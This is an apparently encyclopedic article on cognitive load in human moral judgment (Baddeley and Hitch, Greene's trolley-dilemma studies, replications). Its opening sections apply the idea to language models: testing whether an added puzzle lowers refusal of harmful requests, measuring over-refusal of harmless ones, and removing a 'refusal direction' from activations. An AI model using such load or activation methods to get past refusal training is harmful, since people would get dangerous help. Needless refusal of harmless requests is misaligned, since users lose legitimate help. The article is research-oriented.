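# Cognitive load, human moral judgment and refusal in language models

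## Working memory, secondary tasks and learned refusal

Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information for a few seconds while thinking. Psychologists raise this load, usually by giving people a second task at the same time, to test whether moral judgment and other kinds of thinking depend on working memory. Since 2023, researchers have applied the idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to test whether a hard extra task makes a model less likely to refuse a harmful request.

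Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, asked their subjects whether it would be morally right to push a very large stranger off a footbridge so that his body would stop a runaway trolley. The stranger would die, but five workmen on the tracks would live. Psychologists call such a case a sacrificial dilemma because harming one person would prevent greater harm to others. To add a secondary task, an experimenter could have a subject memorise seven digits before reading the story and recite them after answering. Similarly, a user could send a language model a request it would normally decline, together with a difficult logic puzzle, and ask it to do both. If the digits changed the subject's judgment and the puzzle changed the model's response, that would not show that the same thing had happened in both cases. That depends on how the digits affect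 the subject and on whether anything in the model serves the same function as human working memory.

### Filling the store

Baddeley and Hitch (1974), in *Working Memory*, tested whether reasoning, comprehension and learning all draw on one short-term store by having people do these tasks while holding other material in memory. In the reasoning experiments, a student read a sentence such as "A is not preceded by B", saw the letters AB, and pressed a key for true or false. Holding one or two letters in memory did not reliably change the students' speed. When twelve students recited a random six-digit number while reasoning, they took 4.27 seconds per problem instead of 2.79, and the delay was greatest on the harder sentences, the passives and negatives. To check whether talking alone slowed them, the same students also repeated the word "the" or counted from one to six over and over, which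 added less than half a second. Most of the delay seems to have come from storing the digits.

Their errors rose only from 8.1 to 10.3 per cent, though, under a load close to the most that many people can hold. In a 1992 article titled *Working Memory*, like the earlier chapter, Baddeley recalled that the disruption was much smaller than a single store would predict. He and Hitch had therefore proposed a system with three parts: a central executive that directs attention, a phonological loop that maintains speech sounds by silent repetition, and a visuospatial sketch pad that holds images. Digits mainly occupy the loop, which matters when choosing a secondary task. A concurrent verbal task did not affect how well chess players picked their next move, whereas tasks that occupied the sketch pad or the executive made them worse at it. If remembering a string of digits leaves a moral judgment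 unchanged, the digits may have occupied a part of working memory that the judgment does not use.

Researchers disagree about how much the store holds. George Miller's 1956 figure of seven items was a rough estimate. Cowan, in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), argued for three to five chunks, a chunk being a group that the person already knows as a unit. People manage seven digits by grouping them and repeating them under their breath. In experiments that *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reviews, Chen and Cowan prevented this repetition, and people then recalled about three chunks. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* sets out another disagreement, between a "slots" theory and a "resource" theory. In the slots theory, an extra item doesn't affect memory of the others until the slots run out, whereas in the resource theory all items share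 one pool, so each addition makes memory of the others less precise. Under either theory, a light load may have no visible effect. Hitch et al. (2024) note in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* that there was little or no interference when the load was well below a person's memory span.

*Consistent Failure to Produce a Cognitive Load Effect in Visual Working Memory* gives two mundane explanations for finding no effect of load: the secondary task was too easy, or people did not do it. Baddeley and Hitch had already run into the second problem. In one experiment they gave students six letters to remember during each reasoning problem. They told one group to treat both tasks as equally important. That group reasoned almost as fast as without the letters (3.46 seconds against 3.27), which on its own would have suggested that the load did nothing, but its recall fell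 from 5.5 letters out of six to 3.7. They told another group that its reasoning times would count only if recall was perfect. That group remembered 5.0 letters and took 4.73 seconds instead of 2.73.

Load experiments need a manipulation check, a measurement showing that the load was really there. A good check shows both that participants did the memory task and that it left them less capacity for other tasks. In *Consumer Preference for Food Bundles under Cognitive Load*, a grocery-shopping experiment, people under a seven-digit load recalled the number correctly about 90 per cent of the time and were 9 per cent less accurate at arithmetic. Many studies check only recall. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* had people memorise dot patterns and excluded the five who got 75 per cent or less of them right. Recall was slightly better with the hard patterns (90.9 per cent) than with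 the easy ones (88.4 per cent), so participants probably didn't neglect the hard patterns, but these scores don't show how much more demanding those patterns were. *Separate and unequal* compared people holding eight digits in memory with people holding two while they judged moral vignettes, and dropped participants who had recorded no digits at all. Many of the dilemma studies collected in Rehren's (2024) *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* report neither kind of check.

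### Type 1 and Type 2 processing

Most researchers who load working memory during a judgment have dual-process theory in mind. This theory holds that judgments come from fast, effortless processes (Type 1) and slow, effortful ones (Type 2). In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) define the two types more narrowly. A Type 1 process runs automatically once triggered and does not require working memory. A Type 2 process requires working memory because it involves entertaining a supposition, keeping it separate from what one believes, and working out what would follow. Speed, awareness and correctness often correlate with this difference but do not define it, so a quick answer can be reasoned and an intuitive answer can be right. In their account, Type 1 processing supplies a default answer, which Type 2 processing sometimes changes.

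The theory is testable because it predicts that load will push answers in a particular direction instead of merely adding mistakes. Evans and Stanovich illustrate this with arguments whose conclusions are believable but do not follow. Told that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap, 71 per cent of people accepted the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is true but does not follow. When the conclusion was unbelievable, 10 per cent accepted an equally bad argument. People rely on believability even more under a memory load or a deadline, which they would not do if they were guessing. Joshua Greene's theory of moral judgment likewise predicts that load makes people less willing to sacrifice one person to save five. These shifts may be small, however. According to *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, load and time pressure reduce analytical answers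 only slightly, so some answers once credited to slow thinking must also be available quickly.

### How a model reads, reasons and learns to refuse

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes its answer one token at a time, computing each from the text so far. For every token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a fixed stack of layers (32 in Meta's Llama 3 8B). A token in a hard proof goes through the same number of layers as a token in a greeting, so the model cannot spend longer on a difficult step as the woman on the footbridge can. It can do more computation only by writing more tokens. A reasoning model does this by producing a chain of thought, text that it writes for itself before it answers, and each token of that text brings another pass through the layers.

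Within the layers, an operation called attention lets each token take in information from the tokens before it, in proportions that add up to one. If the prompt grows, the share that any one passage receives can fall, which researchers call attention dilution. But the puzzle and the harmful request both stay in the model's context word for word, and attention can reach back to either at any point, whereas the woman loses her digits within seconds unless she keeps repeating them. This is probably the biggest difference between the two cases. If the model runs short of something, it has to be something other than memory for the text, perhaps the share of attention or the amount of work that fits into a fixed number of layers.

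Refusal comes from training. A base model has learned only to continue text, although Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that even base models refuse a fair amount. Developers then train it on sample conversations in which an assistant helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. Next, they have people or another model rate the model's own answers, often against written principles, and adjust the network to make highly rated answers more likely. Some developers also train reasoning models to consult a safety policy in their chain of thought before answering. The resulting disposition to refuse is spread through the model's weights and is separate from any filter a company may put around its product. Nobody wrote a checking step that has to run before each reply. It is therefore an open question whether refusal is more like a habit that a harmful request triggers or deliberation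 that needs spare capacity. Experiments that add cognitive load are one way to find out.

### Measuring refusal

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it declines, for example when somebody asks how to kill a frozen computer program. The refusal gap is the difference between them:

refusal gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

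A model that declines 90 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of 100 harmless ones has a gap of 85 percentage points between its two refusal rates. A model that declines everything looks very safe if judged by its refusal rate of 100 per cent, but its gap is zero. It either cannot tell the two kinds of request apart or does not act on the difference. This matters for studies of load because a long and confusing prompt might make a model decline more of everything. However, a model that declines nothing also has a gap of zero, and refusal rates of 90 and 40 per cent give the same gap as rates of 50 and 0 per cent, so it is useful to have both rates as well as the gap.

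Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, produced the model that refuses everything. They altered the activations of Google's Gemma 2 so as to push it towards refusal, and under most of their interventions it declined 98 to 100 per cent of the harmful prompts and 97 to 100 per cent of the harmless ones. Its accuracy on the mixed set was about 50 per cent, as it had to be. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, accuracy equals one half plus half the gap, so a gap of zero is no better than tossing a coin. (They had picked the prompts so that the unaltered model got exactly half of each sort wrong. Its gap was therefore zero too, and the intervention raised both rates together.)

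The harmless requests also need to be embedded in the same tasks as the harmful ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) put prompts into twelve task frames, such as translation or sentiment analysis, and found that each frame forms its own cluster in the model's activations. Harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused stayed in their task's cluster rather than joining the refused harmful prompts. Embedding a request in another task thus changes the model's internal state whether or not the task is difficult. A study that adds a puzzle only to the harmful requests cannot separate the effect of the puzzle's difficulty from the effect of embedding the request in a task.

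Researchers can also look for refusal inside the model. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues described what has become the standard tool, the refusal direction. They averaged a model's activations over a set of harmful requests, averaged them over a set of harmless ones, and subtracted:

refusal direction = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

Adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. The further a new prompt's activations lie along the direction, the stronger the push towards refusal. A researcher can measure this with and without a secondary task, before the model starts its response.

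Refusal directions are harder to interpret than they seemed in 2024. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and typically found values of 0.4 to 0.6. Pushing a model along any of the eleven raised refusals in much the same way. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording, with one producing moral objections and another terse confusion. Yet with the safety direction removed, models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues explain these results by a shared core with more specialised parts around it. They also cite Zhang and Sun (2026), who separated a direction for detecting harm from one for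 carrying out the refusal. Harm recognition, the information inside a model that separates harmful from harmless requests, could therefore survive a load that stops the model from acting on it. All of this evidence comes from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, small by the standards of 2026, and larger ones may be organised differently.

### Four things that go by the name of load

Researchers use "load" for at least four changes: harder work, more text, less time and less computation. Reciting digits makes the work harder. Attaching a puzzle to a request does too, but it also adds text, so researchers need to separate the two effects. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, gave five open models reasoning problems with and without a secondary task. On mathematical word problems, accuracy was 88.3 per cent with no extra task, 82.2 per cent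 when the model also had to count keywords, and 88.5 per cent when it had to keep a three-word sequence in memory. The memory task, which is the closest of these to reciting digits, did not lower accuracy on these problems, as one might expect of a system that can look back at the words. But on analogies the same task lowered accuracy from 45.0 to 38.5 per cent, so the ability to look back cannot fully explain the results.

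Length alone explains little of this. When Gupta and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the mathematical problems without adding any, accuracy fell from 89.5 to 55.1 per cent. The usual way to rule out length is a matched-length control, which adds as much text as the load condition but little extra work. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) used one with two models that had to count while doing another task. The control hardly changed how far either model could count, but several of the harder tasks did change it. Under one type of load, Claude Sonnet 5 kept its count while its accuracy on the load task fell to between 66 and 79 per cent, much as the students of 1974 kept up their reasoning speed but forgot the letters. Studies of models therefore need a manipulation check too. Gupta and colleagues scored only the main answer, so their accuracy figures cannot reveal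 such a trade-off.

Time pressure is a different manipulation from cognitive load. Tinghög and colleagues tested the two in separate experiments, and Rehren explains that load leaves people with fewer mental resources for the judgment, while a deadline leaves them with too little time. Remembering digits mostly slowed Baddeley and Hitch's students down, but under a strict deadline it might have caused errors instead. A language model faces no comparable time pressure. An instruction to hurry only adds text to its prompt, unless it leads the model to write a shorter chain of thought, which reduces the amount of computation.

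Researchers can cut a model's computation directly, by capping its chain of thought or removing layers, without changing the request. Human studies have no clean equivalent, but the closest are perhaps the experiments in Rehren's collection that test people after a sleepless night or an exhausting task, when they have less mental capacity for the same dilemma. A model with fewer layers has no second task competing for its capacity, so if it refuses less often, that is not yet evidence that adding a puzzle to the prompt would also reduce refusals.

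## How load experiments shaped the dual-process theory of moral judgment, 2001–2013

Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, predicted that cognitive load makes people less willing to sacrifice one person to save five. His prediction grew out of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle. In the Switch dilemma, a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five workmen onto a siding, where it will kill one workman. Most people find this acceptable. In the Footbridge dilemma, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Most people find this unacceptable, even though one person again dies and five live. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether anything justifies the difference in these judgments, while Greene wanted to know what causes it.

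### An automatic no and an effortful yes

In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) attributes the difference to a conflict between two processes. The thought of pushing a man to his death automatically triggers a strong negative emotion, while the thought of pulling a lever triggers little or none. Slower, effortful reasoning compares costs and benefits, and it favours saving the five in both dilemmas. This reasoning meets little resistance in Switch, but in Footbridge it has to overcome the emotion and usually fails. On this account, people who approve of pushing have used reasoning to override their initial emotional reaction.

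Greene calls approval of the harmful act a "characteristically utilitarian" judgment, after the moral theory that ranks acts by their consequences. He calls disapproval "characteristically deontological", after theories that hold some acts to be wrong regardless of the good they do. The labels describe a person's answer, not their reasons, so someone who would push the stranger out of indifference to his life also counts as utilitarian.

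In 2001 Greene and four colleagues tested the theory with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. The signal is too noisy to compare only two stories, so they needed a set of dilemmas like Switch and another like Footbridge. They had to guess which features mattered. They classed a dilemma as "personal" if the act would cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group and would do more than deflect an existing threat onto somebody else. All other dilemmas were "impersonal". Brain regions that were then associated with emotion were more active when people considered personal dilemmas, and regions associated with working memory were more active for impersonal ones. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that this result compares types of dilemma rather than types of answer. It did not show that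 people who said yes to a dilemma had used different brain regions from people who said no to the same one.

Greene and his colleagues used response times to study the answers themselves. They expected something like the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green, because they can't help reading the word. Someone who calls pushing the stranger "appropriate" would likewise have to overcome an automatic response, and so should take longer than someone who calls it "inappropriate". As predicted, approving answers in personal dilemmas were markedly slower than disapproving ones.

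### How the first evidence fell apart

McGuire, Langdon and two colleagues reanalyzed the response times and found that a handful of dilemmas had produced the whole difference between "yes" and "no" answers. In these dilemmas, the personal harm had no real justification, and almost everybody condemned it at once. Suppose that people take six seconds to answer any hard dilemma, whether they say yes or no, and three seconds to condemn a killing that nobody would defend. If half of all "no" answers come from the easy cases, the average "no" takes 4.5 seconds and the average "yes" takes six. Approval then seems to require extra thought, even though the two answers took equally long in every hard dilemma. When McGuire and colleagues removed the easy cases from the data, the difference disappeared.

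Greene fully accepted McGuire and colleagues' reanalysis and wrote that the 2001 response times gave his theory no support. Liane Young had told him about a similar reanalysis earlier, and her finding was part of the reason he ran a load experiment. But he rejected their larger conclusion that the theory had lost its support. The three criteria for a personal dilemma were a guess about what triggers the emotion, and the theory could be right even if that guess was wrong. People might react to physical contact, the intention to harm, or the use of their own muscular force. Greene conceded that the theory could also be wrong even if the criteria were right, because a single system might weigh the same features of an act against the number of lives saved.

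In 2004, *The Neural Bases of Cognitive Conflict and Control in Moral Judgment*, by Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, reported that brain regions associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control were involved in resolving difficult personal dilemmas. One of these regions, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, was more active when people gave the utilitarian answer than when they gave the other. But an area associated with emotion was also more active with utilitarian answers. Quinlan and Cohen recount that Greene and his co-authors admitted this counted against simply equating utilitarian judgment with "cognition" and the opposite judgment with "emotion".

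Other researchers had found that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps to produce emotional responses, made about five times as many utilitarian judgments as healthy people in difficult personal dilemmas. This supports the half of the theory concerned with emotion, since removing the aversion seems to leave more people willing to push. It gives less support to the claim that a utilitarian answer takes effort. Greene supported that claim with studies in which people who enjoy thinking, or who have a larger working memory, gave more utilitarian answers. But in the working-memory study, by Moore, Clark and Kane (2008), the slowest answers were refusals to act in impersonal dilemmas, which the theory gives no reason to expect. The researchers also concluded that their data did not support the idea that people must override an emotion to approve of a harmful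 act.

All this evidence about effort is correlational. A brain region may be active during utilitarian judgments without producing them, and people with large working memories differ from others in many other ways. Experimenters can learn more about causes by occupying part of a person's working memory and observing how their judgments change.

### Watching for a 5

Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, ran a load experiment with 82 participants. They focused on "high-conflict" personal dilemmas, in which the harm has a clear justification and people reliably disagree about it. The best known is the crying baby dilemma. You are hiding with other villagers from enemy soldiers when your baby begins to cry. Unless you smother the baby, the soldiers will find and kill everyone, including the baby. About 60 per cent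 of people choose to smother it. Because opinion was so evenly divided, the researchers had many answers of both kinds to compare, and easy condemnations did not distort the averages as they had in 2001.

The text of each dilemma appeared on a screen one character at a time, presumably to help keep everyone reading at the same pace, while a stream of single digits scrolled past beneath it. In both conditions, participants answered the dilemma with a yes or a no. In the load condition, they also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. This task required them to keep checking the stream rather than hold a number in memory, so it probably occupied what Baddeley and Hitch called the central executive more than the phonological loop.

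Greene and his co-authors predicted that load would make utilitarian judgments slower, rarer, or both. Load did slow utilitarian judgments, but deontological judgments were, if anything, slightly faster, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pattern also held when the researchers analysed the results dilemma by dilemma, the kind of check that had exposed the problem with the 2001 data. General distraction is hard to accept as the explanation, since it ought to slow both kinds of judgment. The digit task seems to have used up something people needed to make utilitarian judgments but not deontological ones.

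However, the load did not make utilitarian judgments less frequent. Participants were as likely to approve of smothering the baby when they had to watch for the digit 5 as when they did not.

This result is a problem for the theory. If the automatic response favours no, and only effortful reasoning can change it to yes, then disrupting that reasoning should stop some people from changing their answer to yes. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* called the result puzzling and suggested that the two processes might not compete. Greene and his co-authors had speculated that participants "were determined to push through" the load, but the article objected that this makes sense only if participants knew in advance that they wanted to reach a utilitarian answer.

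The objection has some force, though perhaps for a different reason. People can resolve to finish thinking without knowing what they will conclude, and Baddeley and Hitch's students seem to have done much the same while remembering six digits. In the 2008 experiment, however, load did not delay the answers of people who said no. If everyone had finished thinking, some would have weighed the lives and still said no, and their answers would have been delayed too. So most people who said no must have skipped the effortful reasoning, and load cannot have changed how many people skipped it. This is possible, but it means that load affects how long people spend weighing outcomes, not whether they start or what they conclude. That is much weaker than the claim that load pushes people back to their intuitions.

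The theory also needed an addition to account for the control condition. If utilitarian judgments take effort, they should be slower than deontological ones even without a load. Greene divided the participants into those who often gave utilitarian answers and those who rarely did. Load slowed the utilitarian judgments of both groups. Without load, participants who rarely gave utilitarian answers were slower when they did, as the theory predicts, but those who often gave them were faster when they did. The more utilitarian a person was overall, the faster their utilitarian judgments were, though this correlation was absent under load. Greene inferred that some additional process speeds up habitual utilitarians when nothing is distracting them, and left it to future research to identify. It might be practice, since a person who has settled on counting lives doesn't have to work out each case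 afresh.

A more mundane explanation for the main result is that the load consisted of numbers. People who approve of a sacrifice often do so because of the number of lives saved, so a stream of digits may have made them recheck the numbers, while people who think that smothering a baby is simply wrong had none to check. Scientific American proposed repeating the experiment with letters, colours or faces. Later researchers asked people to remember patterns of dots instead, and according to *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* utilitarian choices became less common in two such studies, so confusion over digits is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

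Unlike the 2008 experiment, those studies also found that load changed the answers themselves. Trémolière et al. (2012) used an extreme load and found that utilitarian responses became less frequent. Both results could be right if a light load delays reasoning and a heavy one stops it, as might be the case. Tiredness seems to act more like a light load, since the 2014 paper *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites two studies in which sleep-deprived people took longer to make utilitarian judgments. But it is easy to come up with such an explanation after the fact. Testing it would require varying the load in steps within one experiment to see whether response times begin to change at a lighter load than the answers do.

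### Separating the two inclinations

A deeper limitation of counting yeses and noes is that people can give the same answer for different reasons. A person who says no to the crying baby dilemma may feel a strong aversion to killing the child or may have given little weight to the villagers. Both cases count as deontological, because every answer that is not utilitarian does. People who say yes may do so because they deliberate well or because harming someone bothers them less (Patil et al., 2021). So if load reduces the number of yeses, it may have weakened people's weighing of outcomes or strengthened their aversion to harm.

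In *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) separated aversion to harm from concern for outcomes using process dissociation, a technique Larry Jacoby introduced in 1991. They presented each harmful act in two versions. In the incongruent version, the harm produces the better outcome, so the two inclinations lead to opposite answers. All the sacrificial dilemmas described so far are of this type. In the congruent version, the harm does not produce the better outcome. For example, if the soldiers would only put the villagers to work for a few days, smothering the baby would lead to a worse outcome than sparing it, so both inclinations would lead a person to reject it.

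Let U be the probability that the weighing of outcomes decides a person's answer, and let D be the probability that aversion to harm decides it when the weighing of outcomes does not. If neither decides, the person accepts the harm. Write u_c for the rate at which someone calls harm unacceptable in congruent dilemmas and u_i for the rate in incongruent ones. In a congruent dilemma, either inclination is enough for a rejection:

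u_c = U + (1 − U) × D

In an incongruent dilemma, weighing outcomes leads to approval, so only aversion can produce a rejection:

u_i = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D:

U = u_c − u_i

D = u_i / (1 − U)

Suppose that without load a person rejects harm in 80 per cent of congruent dilemmas and 50 per cent of incongruent ones. Then U is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and D is 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71. Out of 100 answers, weighing outcomes determines 30, aversion to harm determines 50, and neither determines the other 20. This person approves of the harm in 50 out of 100 incongruent dilemmas. The model attributes 30 of those approvals to weighing outcomes and 20 to having no objection, whereas a simple count would attribute all 50 to utilitarian thinking.

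Suppose that under load the person rejects 75.7 per cent of the harms in congruent dilemmas and 60.7 per cent in incongruent ones. U falls to 0.757 − 0.607 = 0.15, half of what it was. D is 0.607 / 0.85, still 0.71. The load has halved the influence of outcomes without changing the aversion to harm. The table compares this case with two others in which something else has changed. All the figures are invented.

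| What has changed | u_c | u_i | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no load) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Outcomes count for less | 0.757 | 0.607 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Aversion to harm is stronger | 0.907 | 0.607 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Half of all answers are guesses | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

A researcher who used only ordinary sacrificial dilemmas would see only the third column. Weaker concern for outcomes and stronger aversion to harm both raise the rate in that column to 0.607, and only the congruent dilemmas can distinguish them. Guessing reduces both inclinations but leaves the rate for sacrificial dilemmas unchanged at 0.50. Load could therefore have had a real effect in 2008, even though the frequency of utilitarian answers did not change, if it weakened both concern for outcomes and aversion to harm. The response times make this unlikely, since load did not slow the deontological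 judgments, but high-conflict dilemmas alone cannot rule it out.

In Conway and Gawronski's load experiment, 56 participants judged both kinds of dilemma. The load task required memorising a string of digits, whereas the 2008 task had required monitoring. Load reduced participants' utilitarian inclinations but did not affect their deontological inclinations (second row of the table). Participants under load also made fewer utilitarian choices by the ordinary count. Because this change was visible without process dissociation, that method cannot explain why Greene and his co-authors saw no change in the frequency of utilitarian choices.

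In the next experiment, Conway and Gawronski tried to increase participants' empathy. Deontological inclinations rose and utilitarian ones stayed the same. Together, the two experiments support Greene's theory better than either does alone, because each manipulation changed the inclination that the theory links it to and had no detectable effect on the other. If load had changed the utilitarian measure only because that measure is more sensitive, the empathy manipulation should have changed it too.

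However, an experiment with 56 people can easily miss a modest effect, so failing to detect one does not establish that load spares the aversion to harm. The model also assumes that people make no mistakes, as Quinlan and Cohen observe, and this matters particularly under load. Anyone who weighs the outcomes is supposed to choose the answer with the better outcome, so a participant who tries to weigh them, gets muddled and gives the wrong answer counts as not having weighed them at all. A fall in U could therefore mean that people under load stop thinking about outcomes or that they still think about them but do it badly. Load impairs the weighing of outcomes in either case, but a remedy for one problem might not help with the other.

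### The direction of the effect

Greene's theory predicts that people under cognitive load should reject harm more often in sacrificial dilemmas, although one might expect them to let more of it through. In these dilemmas, the objection to harm is automatic and the argument for it takes effort, so a person busy with a digit task should refuse to push the stranger more often. On this theory, load erodes moral judgment only in the sense that it impairs the weighing of outcomes, while the aversion to harm remains intact. A utilitarian would consider the resulting judgments worse, but someone who believes it is always wrong to kill an innocent person would consider them better.

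The prediction reverses when the harm serves no greater good, as in congruent dilemmas. In the invented example, load raised the rejection rate from 50 to 60.7 per cent in incongruent dilemmas but lowered it from 80 to 75.7 per cent in congruent ones. People normally reject a pointless harm both because it is cruel and because its results are poor, and load weakens the second reason. The fall is small because the aversion to harm still accounts for most of the rejections. Dangerous requests to a chatbot seldom serve a greater good, so for these the human theory predicts at most a slight drop in refusals under load, and only if the model has something like an automatic aversion to harm.

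By 2013, the load evidence for the theory consisted of one experiment in which load slowed utilitarian judgments without making them less common, and a few small experiments in which load made them less common. Larger experiments after 2014 often found neither effect.

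## Replications and pooled evidence on load and moral judgment, 2014–2025

The load experiments that supported Greene's theory up to 2013 had at most 110 participants each. Experiments that small tend to exaggerate any effect they find. From 2014, psychologists ran larger experiments, looked for ways to separate a person's first reaction from their considered answer, and eventually pooled the results, finding little of the original effect.

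One of the last clear successes for Greene's theory also contained a puzzling result. In 2014 Trémolière and Bonnefon had 213 people remember dot patterns while judging dilemmas in which one death would save either five people or 500. A hard pattern made people less willing to kill one to save five, as the theory predicts. It made no difference when the death would save 500, supposedly because that choice takes little thought. Quinlan and Cohen describe another reading of the data. People with an easy pattern approved of the killing about equally often whether it saved five or 500, and only those with a hard pattern approved more often for 500. If weighing numbers takes effort, load should have made people less sensitive to the number of lives saved, but it made them more sensitive.

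### A larger experiment

Tinghög and colleagues tested load and time pressure on 1,413 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Besides the Switch and Footbridge dilemmas, subjects judged whether to divert deadly fumes from a hospital room with three patients to a room with one, and whether to throw an injured passenger out of an overloaded lifeboat.

In the load experiment, the 143 people under load gave utilitarian answers 46.0 per cent of the time and the 168 controls 50.7 per cent, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.11). Only the fumes dilemma showed a significant effect on its own, with 69 per cent approving under load and 80 per cent without it (p = 0.017). There were five comparisons, counting two versions of the lifeboat story, and correcting for that number would lower the significance threshold to 0.01, which the fumes result does not meet.

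The time-pressure experiment was larger, with 543 people who had to answer within 35 seconds and 559 who had to wait at least that long. The hurried group gave slightly more utilitarian answers (48.6 per cent against 45.3), the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. In Footbridge, the dilemma for which the theory makes its clearest prediction, 25 per cent of the hurried group approved of pushing, against 15 per cent of the other group. Thirty-five seconds may not be short enough to prevent reflection, though. Tinghög and colleagues checked the manipulation by giving other people a puzzle about jellybeans. The hurried ones chose the intuitive but worse option more often (33.8 per cent against 18.3), but their deadline was seven seconds rather than 35.

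The load experiment has a different weakness, which is that it combined two manipulations. All subjects first watched a silent seven-minute film of an interview, and those in the load group had to avoid looking at words that appeared at the bottom of the screen. About 115 subjects then judged the dilemmas with no other task. The other 195 or so also held numbers in memory while they answered, with seven-digit sequences such as 7584930 for the load group and easy ones such as 112 for the control group.

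The film tests ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited reserve, which stays low for a while after hard mental work. Hagger and colleagues in 2016 and Vohs and colleagues in 2021 each organised a preregistered replication across many laboratories, and both found an effect close to zero. The film may therefore not have affected people's reasoning. The load group also found it only slightly more tiring than the controls did (3.18 against 2.81 on a five-point scale).

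The failure to replicate ego depletion is not evidence against an effect of load during a task, though. Baddeley and Hitch's students slowed down while they were holding digits in memory, and that effect doesn't depend on a mental reserve staying depleted afterwards. Remembering digits also seems to have been demanding in Tinghög's experiment. The load group rated the effort at 3.61 out of 6, compared with 1.60 for the controls, and about a quarter of the load group forgot at least one sequence. But only about 195 people took part in this test of load during a task, so the experiment is a good deal smaller than it looks.

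To judge what an experiment of a given size can rule out, one needs its statistical power, the chance that it detects an effect if the effect is real. Researchers express the size of an effect, d, as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For two equal groups, a 5 per cent significance threshold and 80 per cent power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

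n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors a difference must reach to count as significant, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed for a true difference to reach significance four times out of five. With about 155 people per group, the load experiment could reliably detect a d of 0.32. The time-pressure experiment had about 550 per group and could detect a d of 0.17. The group sizes and p-value in the load experiment imply an observed d of about 0.18, in the direction Greene predicted. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect of load, but a small effect is still quite possible.

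### What people answer first

Comparing a group under cognitive load with one that is not cannot show how any one person reached an answer, so Bago and De Neys (2019) asked everyone twice. *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (De Neys, 2020) explains that people first gave the answer that came to mind, under a strict deadline and while memorising a complex visual pattern. They then answered the same dilemma again with no pattern to remember and no time limit. If a utilitarian judgment comes from overriding an intuition, most people whose final answer was utilitarian should have first given a non-utilitarian one.

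About 87 per cent of the final utilitarian answers had been utilitarian from the start, going by the figures that Quinlan and Cohen give. People answered yes, the utilitarian answer, both times in about 74 per cent of cases. They changed from no to yes in 11 per cent, answered no both times in 10 per cent, and changed from yes to no in the remaining 5 per cent or so.

The same figures also partly support Greene. After reflection, about half of the initial noes became yeses, the utilitarian answer, while only about one in sixteen initial yeses became noes. When reflection changed an answer, it usually did so in the direction he predicted. But answers didn't change often, and the share of utilitarian answers rose only from roughly 79 to 85 per cent.

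Some people may have repeated their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide corrections. But this cannot explain why so many first answers were utilitarian, because people had no earlier answer to be consistent with. The choice of dilemmas is a more serious worry, because Greene's theory was always about cases where people feel a strong aversion to the act. When 79 per cent of people approve at once, they probably feel little aversion. By contrast, at most a quarter of Tinghög's subjects approved of pushing the stranger.

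In *Dual processes and moral conflict* (2017), Białek and De Neys tested whether people who reject a sacrifice still notice, under cognitive load, that it would do some good. They compared dilemmas in which two moral considerations conflict with dilemmas in which both favour the same answer. A demanding memory task did not reduce people's sensitivity to the conflict. De Neys and his co-authors take such results to support a hybrid model, in which the aversion to harm and the wish to save more lives are both intuitive. In this model, the stronger intuition determines the first answer, and later thought is most likely to change it when the two are about equally strong.

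In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, a reply to De Neys, Greene (2023) grants that there is "a compelling case" against the idea that sacrificial dilemmas set a fast process against a slow one. He still holds that they engage two distinct processes, one emotional and one rational, and relies above all on studies of patients with brain damage. He may well be right, but load experiments would not show it. They can test whether a process needs working memory, and if neither process does, remembering digits should not affect either.

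### Pooling the studies

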